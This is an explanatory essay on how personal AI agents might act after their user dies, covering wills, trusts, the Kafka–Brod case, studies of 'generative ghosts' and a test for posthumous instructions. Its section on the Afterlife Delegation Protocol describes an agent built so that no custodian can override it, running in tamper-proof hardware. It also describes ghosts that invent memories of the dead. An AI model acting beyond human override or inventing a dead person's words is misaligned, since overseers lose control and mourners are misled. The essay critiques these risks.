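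The executor may also have a duty to preserve evidence before any court gets involved. If the car seller threatens to sue over the $7,500 offer, deleting the notes about the car could lead a judge to penalise the estate. The executor should have the provider keep those notes and the related messages until the dispute is over. The notes on Ana's health are irrelevant to the dispute, so they can still be deleted.

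## Handling instructions to go on acting or speaking for the dead user

Some users will want their agent to keep working after they die, whether to send a single farewell message or to pay for a grandchild's education over twenty years. Users expect to be alive when an ordinary task runs, but they mean these instructions to take effect at death. The agent therefore has better evidence of what the user wanted than it does with an ordinary unfinished task, though it still has no authority over the user's property.

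### Why "give my car to Luis" is not usually a will

Suppose Ana once told her agent, "When I die, give my car to Luis," meaning a neighbour who used to drive her to hospital. The agent has a dated transcript. In California, her statement would almost certainly not be a valid will.

An ordinary California will must be in writing and signed by the person making it and two witnesses. A court can overlook a problem with the witnesses if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person meant the document to be their will when they signed it, but Ana signed nothing. California also accepts a will without witnesses if the signature and the important terms are in the person's handwriting, so a typed chat or a voice recording does not qualify. Some other US states accept electronic wills, but those generally need a signature and witnesses too.

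These formalities show who made the decision and make people stop to think before giving something away, though they can seem pedantic when everyone agrees about what was typed. Anyone holding Ana's unlocked phone could have typed the sentence about Luis, or she may have typed it herself on a day when she was merely grateful for a lift.

If Ana left no will and her daughter is her only child, the car passes to her daughter, subject to Ana's debts. An agent that unlocked the car for Luis would give away the daughter's property, and he might have to return it. The agent should give the executor the exact sentence and its date. Once the estate has paid its debts, the daughter can give Luis the car, and many people in her position would.

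Ana could easily have made the gift binding. California lets a car's owner name a beneficiary on the title. It also lets a will refer to a separate dated list, signed or handwritten, that gives away personal belongings worth up to $5,000 each, including cars. The agent could have helped most when Ana mentioned Luis, by telling her that a chat would not be enough and finding her the right form.

### What an executor or trustee can do

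An executor can sign over the dead user's car, pay the estate's taxes and defend the estate in court. If the executor gives the car to the wrong person, the heirs can make the executor pay for it. Software cannot own the car or compensate anyone for losing it.

A trust suits an instruction that lasts for decades better than an executor does, because an executor's job ends when the estate closes. The person setting up the trust transfers property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must use it for the people the trust is meant to benefit. The trust can outlast that person because the trustee acts as the property's owner, not as a dead person's agent.

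If Ana had put her savings in a living trust, the replacement trustee she named could usually have taken over when she died, without waiting for a court. The 53 days without an executor would have mattered much less for that money. The trustee could also have used an AI agent to schedule payments and keep records, but would have remained responsible for its mistakes. A user who wants spending to continue for decades should therefore give the instructions to a trustee and let the trustee decide whether to use an agent.

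### How long the dead may control property

The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future a person can leave the ownership of property undecided. Under the traditional form of the rule, a gift is invalid unless it is certain from the start to either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone already alive.

Suppose Ana left her savings "to my first descendant who becomes a doctor". That might not happen until 2150, long after everyone alive in 2026 had died. The traditional rule would cancel the gift immediately, even if a grandchild were already in medical school. California now also allows a gift that actually takes effect within 90 years, so a descendant who qualified by 2116 could inherit.

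Several US states have abolished the rule for many trusts, and Florida lets trusts last up to 1,000 years. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but a court can redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical.

A different limit would probably apply if Ana left money to keep her social media account active. That trust would have no person or charity as its beneficiary, and in California a trustee can carry out such a trust for only 21 years, so the posts would have to stop by about 2047.

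Courts also refuse to enforce some instructions because they are wasteful. In Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co. (1975), a woman had used her will to direct her executor to demolish her house in St Louis. Neighbours sued, and a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition because it would harm them and the estate without benefiting anyone. An agent with access to a demolition company's booking system might have just booked the demolition.

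### Kafka's instructions to Max Brod

The best-known argument for disobeying the dead comes from Max Brod, a friend of Franz Kafka. Kafka died in June 1924, leaving notes that asked Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. Brod instead published much of the material, including *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926. He argued that he had told Kafka he would refuse, so Kafka could have chosen someone else if he really wanted the papers burned.

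As Hu and Long point out, a faithful agent would have lit the fire.

Brod's refusal to destroy Kafka's manuscripts does not mean that an agent should disobey a similar request when it thinks the work is good. Brod knew Kafka, had discussed the request with him and took public responsibility for refusing it. The manuscripts also turned out to be masterpieces. People forget the executors who ignored a similar request and embarrassed a family by publishing bad poems. Even Brod's decision had a downside, because it let strangers read diaries that Kafka had wanted destroyed.

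An agent that questioned deletion requests would question those of millions of users, most of whom leave no great unpublished work. Sealing the material before deletion is a better safeguard, because it gives someone like Brod time to ask a court to save it. Nobody is likely to ask a court to save Ana's 80 notes on her health and private life.

### An agent that nobody can override

The Afterlife Delegation Protocol would remove people like Brod from the process. Hu and Long built it as speculative design, a detailed mock-up of a possible future, to see how people respond.

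A user first has a long interview with an AI, which turns vague wishes into specific rules about whom the agent may contact, what it may spend, what it must never do and what would end its work. The user can revise the rules over several weeks and test them in a simulation, where the agent might face a grieving relative, an impersonator or an unexpected request.

Once the system accepts that the user has died, the will's text becomes permanent and the agent receives its own funds. The agent then repeatedly reads the will, checks current events, plans, acts and records its actions. It can hire other agents and move to newer AI models, but the original will still binds it. The agent would run on a blockchain and on computers that anyone can rent without an account, inside protected hardware that even the machine's operator cannot alter.

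The agent may spend only the income from its funds. If it cost $100 a month to run and its investments earned 3% a year after inflation, it would need $40,000 to continue indefinitely, and the heirs would not receive that money. If the income fell, the agent would cut back first to memorial duties and then to preserving its records. Finally, it would go dormant, though anyone could revive it with a donation.

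Hu and Long say that no custodian can override the agent, but their design includes a way to end it. The user must agree in advance to a method, such as a joint decision by descendants, confirmation from a court or a community vote. If the user relied on descendants and the family died out, there might be nobody left to stop it.

#### What participants asked for

Hu and Long report four early observations but do not say how many participants they had, so readers cannot tell how common any of these wishes are.

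- One person wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch any bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- A participant from a Chinese ancestor-veneration background wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on staying active.
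- Some Buddhist participants wanted the agent to keep giving to others, so that the merit would benefit them in later lives. This conflicts with Buddhist teaching about letting go, as Hu and Long acknowledge.
- Christian participants tended to let the agent speak about them but never as them. One asked whether it could keep making amends for something they regretted.

The project also recruits Hindu, Muslim and atheist participants, but the four observations do not cover them. People may ask for more in a simulation than they would if they had to set aside real money. Still, the requests show that users might want an agent to do things that a lawyer drafting a will would not think to ask about.

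#### For and against

Users have good reasons to want an executor that does not depend on other people. Relatives die, lose interest or quarrel. A foundation can drift from its founder's purpose, and a company can shut down the server that holds a family's archive. Someone whose family disapproves of their politics or religion may have nobody they trust to carry out their wishes, and an agent that relatives cannot interfere with could give them peace of mind.

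Nobody can write instructions that will remain sensible for a century. Suppose Ana told an unstoppable agent to donate to a particular animal shelter each year, and in 2060 the shelter's new owners started stealing the donations. A trustee could stop paying, and a court could send the money to another shelter. But the agent might keep paying because Ana's will named that shelter and nobody could amend the will.

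Even if the instructions stay the same, the agent may interpret them differently after it moves to a new AI model. If the agent harmed somebody, there might be no owner or operator to sue. If millions of people left such agents behind, a growing share of property would remain under the control of the dead, who could no longer change their minds.

Hu and Long leave open whether such an agent is desirable. For most people it isn't, because a trust can protect their wishes from relatives for decades while still letting a court deal with fraud or changed circumstances. Users who distrust their families can appoint a professional trustee.

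### Speaking as the user or about the user

A generative ghost is an AI agent that represents a dead person and can say new things in character. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) introduced the term to distinguish these agents from memorial pages and from chatbots that only repeat what the person wrote. A generative ghost might comment on an election held after the person died, or carry out tasks.

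"Generative Ghosts" uses the term generative clone for an agent that imitates a living person. Its example is a busy professional whose agent answers routine emails in her style, so that people think she wrote them. When the person dies, the clone becomes a ghost. Personal agents are unusual because the family does not have to create the ghost. An agent that already writes as its user becomes one unless somebody stops it.

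Morris and Brubaker list seven design choices. The most important one here is whether the ghost speaks as the dead person, which they call reincarnation, or about the dead person, which they call representation. Asked about flowers, a ghost of Ana would answer "I love tulips" under reincarnation and "Ana loved tulips" under representation.

The other choices are:

- whether the person or somebody else created the ghost
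- whether it began working before or after the death
- whether there is one ghost or several for different audiences
- whether it stays as the person was or continues to develop
- whether it has a body, such as a robot or an avatar
- whether it represents a human or an animal, such as a pet

Having several ghosts of Ana could protect privacy, since one made for her client would not need her family stories. It could also let relatives create rival versions of her.

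An AI ghost can be useful as well as comforting. Morris and Brubaker suggest that it might teach a widower to cook a favourite dish, help a family find important documents, or preserve a language that few people still speak. What counts as a healthy relationship with the dead varies by culture. In Māori tradition, for instance, ancestors are guardians who support their descendants.

An agent that goes on acting or speaking for a dead user, sometimes called a ghost, could lead mourners to spend more time with it than with living people. It could also reveal the user's secrets or invent faults the user didn't have. Its notifications could draw someone back into grief while they were trying to do something else, and shutting it down could feel like a second death.

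### What mourners report

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of speaking. The study recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant had a text conversation of about 20 minutes with each version, in random order, and then an interview. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher checked them, occasionally made small edits and pasted them into the chat, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

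Participants generally preferred the AI ghost that spoke as the dead person, and one woman felt she was getting the closure she needed. Another preferred the ghost that spoke about her mother, rather than as her, because it "felt less like impersonating". Tone mattered more than facts. One man lost interest when the ghost greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, even though its facts were right. Smithsonian magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one* gives "champ" and "sweetie" as examples of words that jarred.

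Several participants still talked to the third-person version as if it were the dead person. One called it "Grandpa" and asked for advice. Speaking about the user is more honest than speaking as the user, but it may not prevent a mourner from becoming attached.

Hulick (2026) covered the study for Science News in July under the headline *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*. The headline is fair if "can" means that some people felt comforted during one supervised session. All the participants were willing to try the technology, and many worried that they or others might come to rely on it. The paper is also careless in places, describing one woman's dead relative variously as her grandmother, mother and sister.

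In the Fudan University study *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so most did not need a specialised product. Most reported emotional relief. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the simulation felt to her like being forgiven, although she knew it was not real.

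That is a substantial benefit, especially for someone whose friends have told her to move on. But Li and Lan recruited on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, which probably attracted people who liked the technology. Neither study compared its participants with mourners who had no chatbot, so some of the relief might have come anyway, and it may not last. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) also reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to such a chatbot after losing a partner.

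The people in the Fudan study also chose what to tell the chatbot. One participant deliberately left out her grandmother's private affairs because she believed families should not spread their shame. A ghost built from Ana's agent could start with all 300 notes, including the 120 she wanted kept closed. So the comfort these users found is not a good reason to turn an agent's whole memory into a ghost.

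### How a ghost can change memories

One of the Fudan participants showed an old photo to the simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had been told to wear her scarf but had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the AI had invented it. Another participant was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that.

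In November 2026, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published a paper on this problem, which she calls mnemonic distortion. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), Ward argues that false details from an AI can become part of how we remember someone and may replace our earlier memories.

Ward compares listening to an AI ghost of a dead person to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because much of the biography is familiar and correct, you also believe the parts that are new to you. If the biographer invented some of those parts without saying so, you cannot tell which. A ghost likewise delivers facts, guesses and inventions in the same familiar voice, and unlike a photograph, which can also mislead, it keeps making new claims.

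Ward thinks an AI ghost poses a particular risk to memory because the mourner did not create its false details and has no easy way to check them. This applies even to someone who only wants to feel close to the dead person, because the ghost will still produce new claims. Ward accepts that memory is also unreliable without AI. A sibling's version of a childhood holiday can change your own, and people often imagine what a dead parent would have said.

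The scarf story is a single example, and nobody has measured how often such memories take hold. Ward also argues that the harm depends on how the system works, so developers could reduce it by changing the design. A personal agent has an advantage because it may hold the user's actual words. It could answer a question about tulips by quoting what Ana typed, with the date, and state when it has no quotation. Morris and Brubaker describe Fredbot, an early chatbot that the inventor Ray Kurzweil built to represent his late father. It answered only with exact quotations from material his father had left.

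### Consent that covers more than the first conversation

Permission to create a ghost does not settle who may change it or when it should stop. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public pages of 93 systems, including chatbots, static memorials, pet memorials and tools for copying a living person's voice. For 82 of them, the pages had little information about consent or authority, or about how to object. For 77, they had little about deleting or exporting the data.

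The audit could not detect controls that only customers see, and it relied mainly on English-language pages. But a dead person's brother who objects to a ghost may not be a customer, so he may have only public information.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that the record of who gave permission, and for what, should stay with the ghost as it changes. If Ana agreed that her daughter could talk to a ghost of her, that agreement would not allow the provider to give the ghost a new voice in 2030 or her daughter to put it online.

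If a user wants a ghost, an AI that speaks as them after they die, the agent should help them choose its material, audience and end date while they are alive. Only the mourner should start conversations, so that a notification in the dead user's voice never arrives during a meeting. The provider should give plenty of warning before closing the ghost and let the mourner save the conversations. Without the user's clear consent, the agent should speak about them only in the third person.

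### A test for each instruction

An agent should carry out an instruction after the user's death only if it meets all five of these conditions.

1. **It is lawful.** If it involves the user's property, an executor, trustee or other authorised person has to approve it.
2. **It is clearly the user's.** The user stated it, meant it to apply after death and did not later withdraw it. The agent's guess about what they would have wanted does not count.
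3. **It has limits on time and money.** The user set an end date and a maximum cost, even if the cost is zero.
4. **A living person can stop it.** That person needs enough time and information to do so before any serious harm.
5. **It is honest with whoever receives it.** They know that the user has died, who or what is contacting them, and which words the user wrote.

The agent should apply the test when the user gives the instruction, because the user can still fix any problems. The executor should apply it again after the user dies, when circumstances may have changed. If an instruction fails the test, the agent should leave it paused and show it to the executor.

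The table applies the test to three instructions that Ana might have left.

| Condition | A birthday message to her daughter | $200 a year to her goddaughter | Publishing all her private files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Yes, for an ordinary letter | Only if a will or trust provides the money | Doubtful, because some contain other people's letters and secrets |
| Clearly Ana's | Yes, if she wrote and dated it for this purpose | Yes, if the will or trust sets out the gift | Her general wish may be clear, but she may not have considered every file |
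| Limited | One message, at no cost | 12 gifts, or $2,400 | No, because copies could stay online forever |
| Can be stopped | Her daughter can decline it, and the executor can hold it | The person managing the money can stop paying | Not once the files are public |
| Honest | Yes, with a note explaining who wrote it and when | Yes, if the payment names who is sending it | Readers could mistake the agent's guesses for Ana's words |

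#### The birthday message

The agent may deliver the birthday message if Ana wrote it herself. A few days before her daughter's birthday, it should tell the daughter about the message and ask whether she wants it on the day, later or never. Even a loving message could be painful if it arrived without warning at a party.

If Ana had instead told the agent to write a new message every year and sign it "Mum", the instruction would fail because the messages would falsely appear to come from her and would have no end date. The agent could offer her daughter something Ana really said, with its date.

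If Ana had marked the email to her brother for delivery after her death, the executor should normally let the agent send it once somebody has told her brother that she died, with a note saying when she wrote it. But she scheduled it for an ordinary Friday and probably expected to be there for his reply.

#### The yearly gift

Suppose Ana wants to give her nine-year-old goddaughter $200 on each birthday through the girl's 21st. As with Luis's car, an instruction to the agent is not enough, but Ana could leave $2,400 in her will for the gifts.

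A formal trust could cost more to run than the gifts are worth. California also lets a will leave property to a custodian, an adult who can manage it for a young person until that person turns 25. The agent could remind the custodian each year, and the card should make clear that the gift comes from money Ana left.

#### The private files

Automatic publication has several problems. Ana's files include the 40 notes of what other people told her in confidence, which were not hers to publish. People who wrote to her usually still own the copyright in their letters. If a report of her death were false, the agent could also put her secrets online while she was still alive.

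The best argument for automatic publication is that it could prevent someone powerful from suppressing the truth. If Ana had evidence that her employer was poisoning a river, she might want her agent to publish it after her death so that nobody could stop its release. But she could instead give copies to a journalist or lawyer while she was alive, with instructions about when to use them. The journalist or lawyer could check the evidence and remove the names of people it might endanger, and her employer could not suppress it by shutting down her agent.
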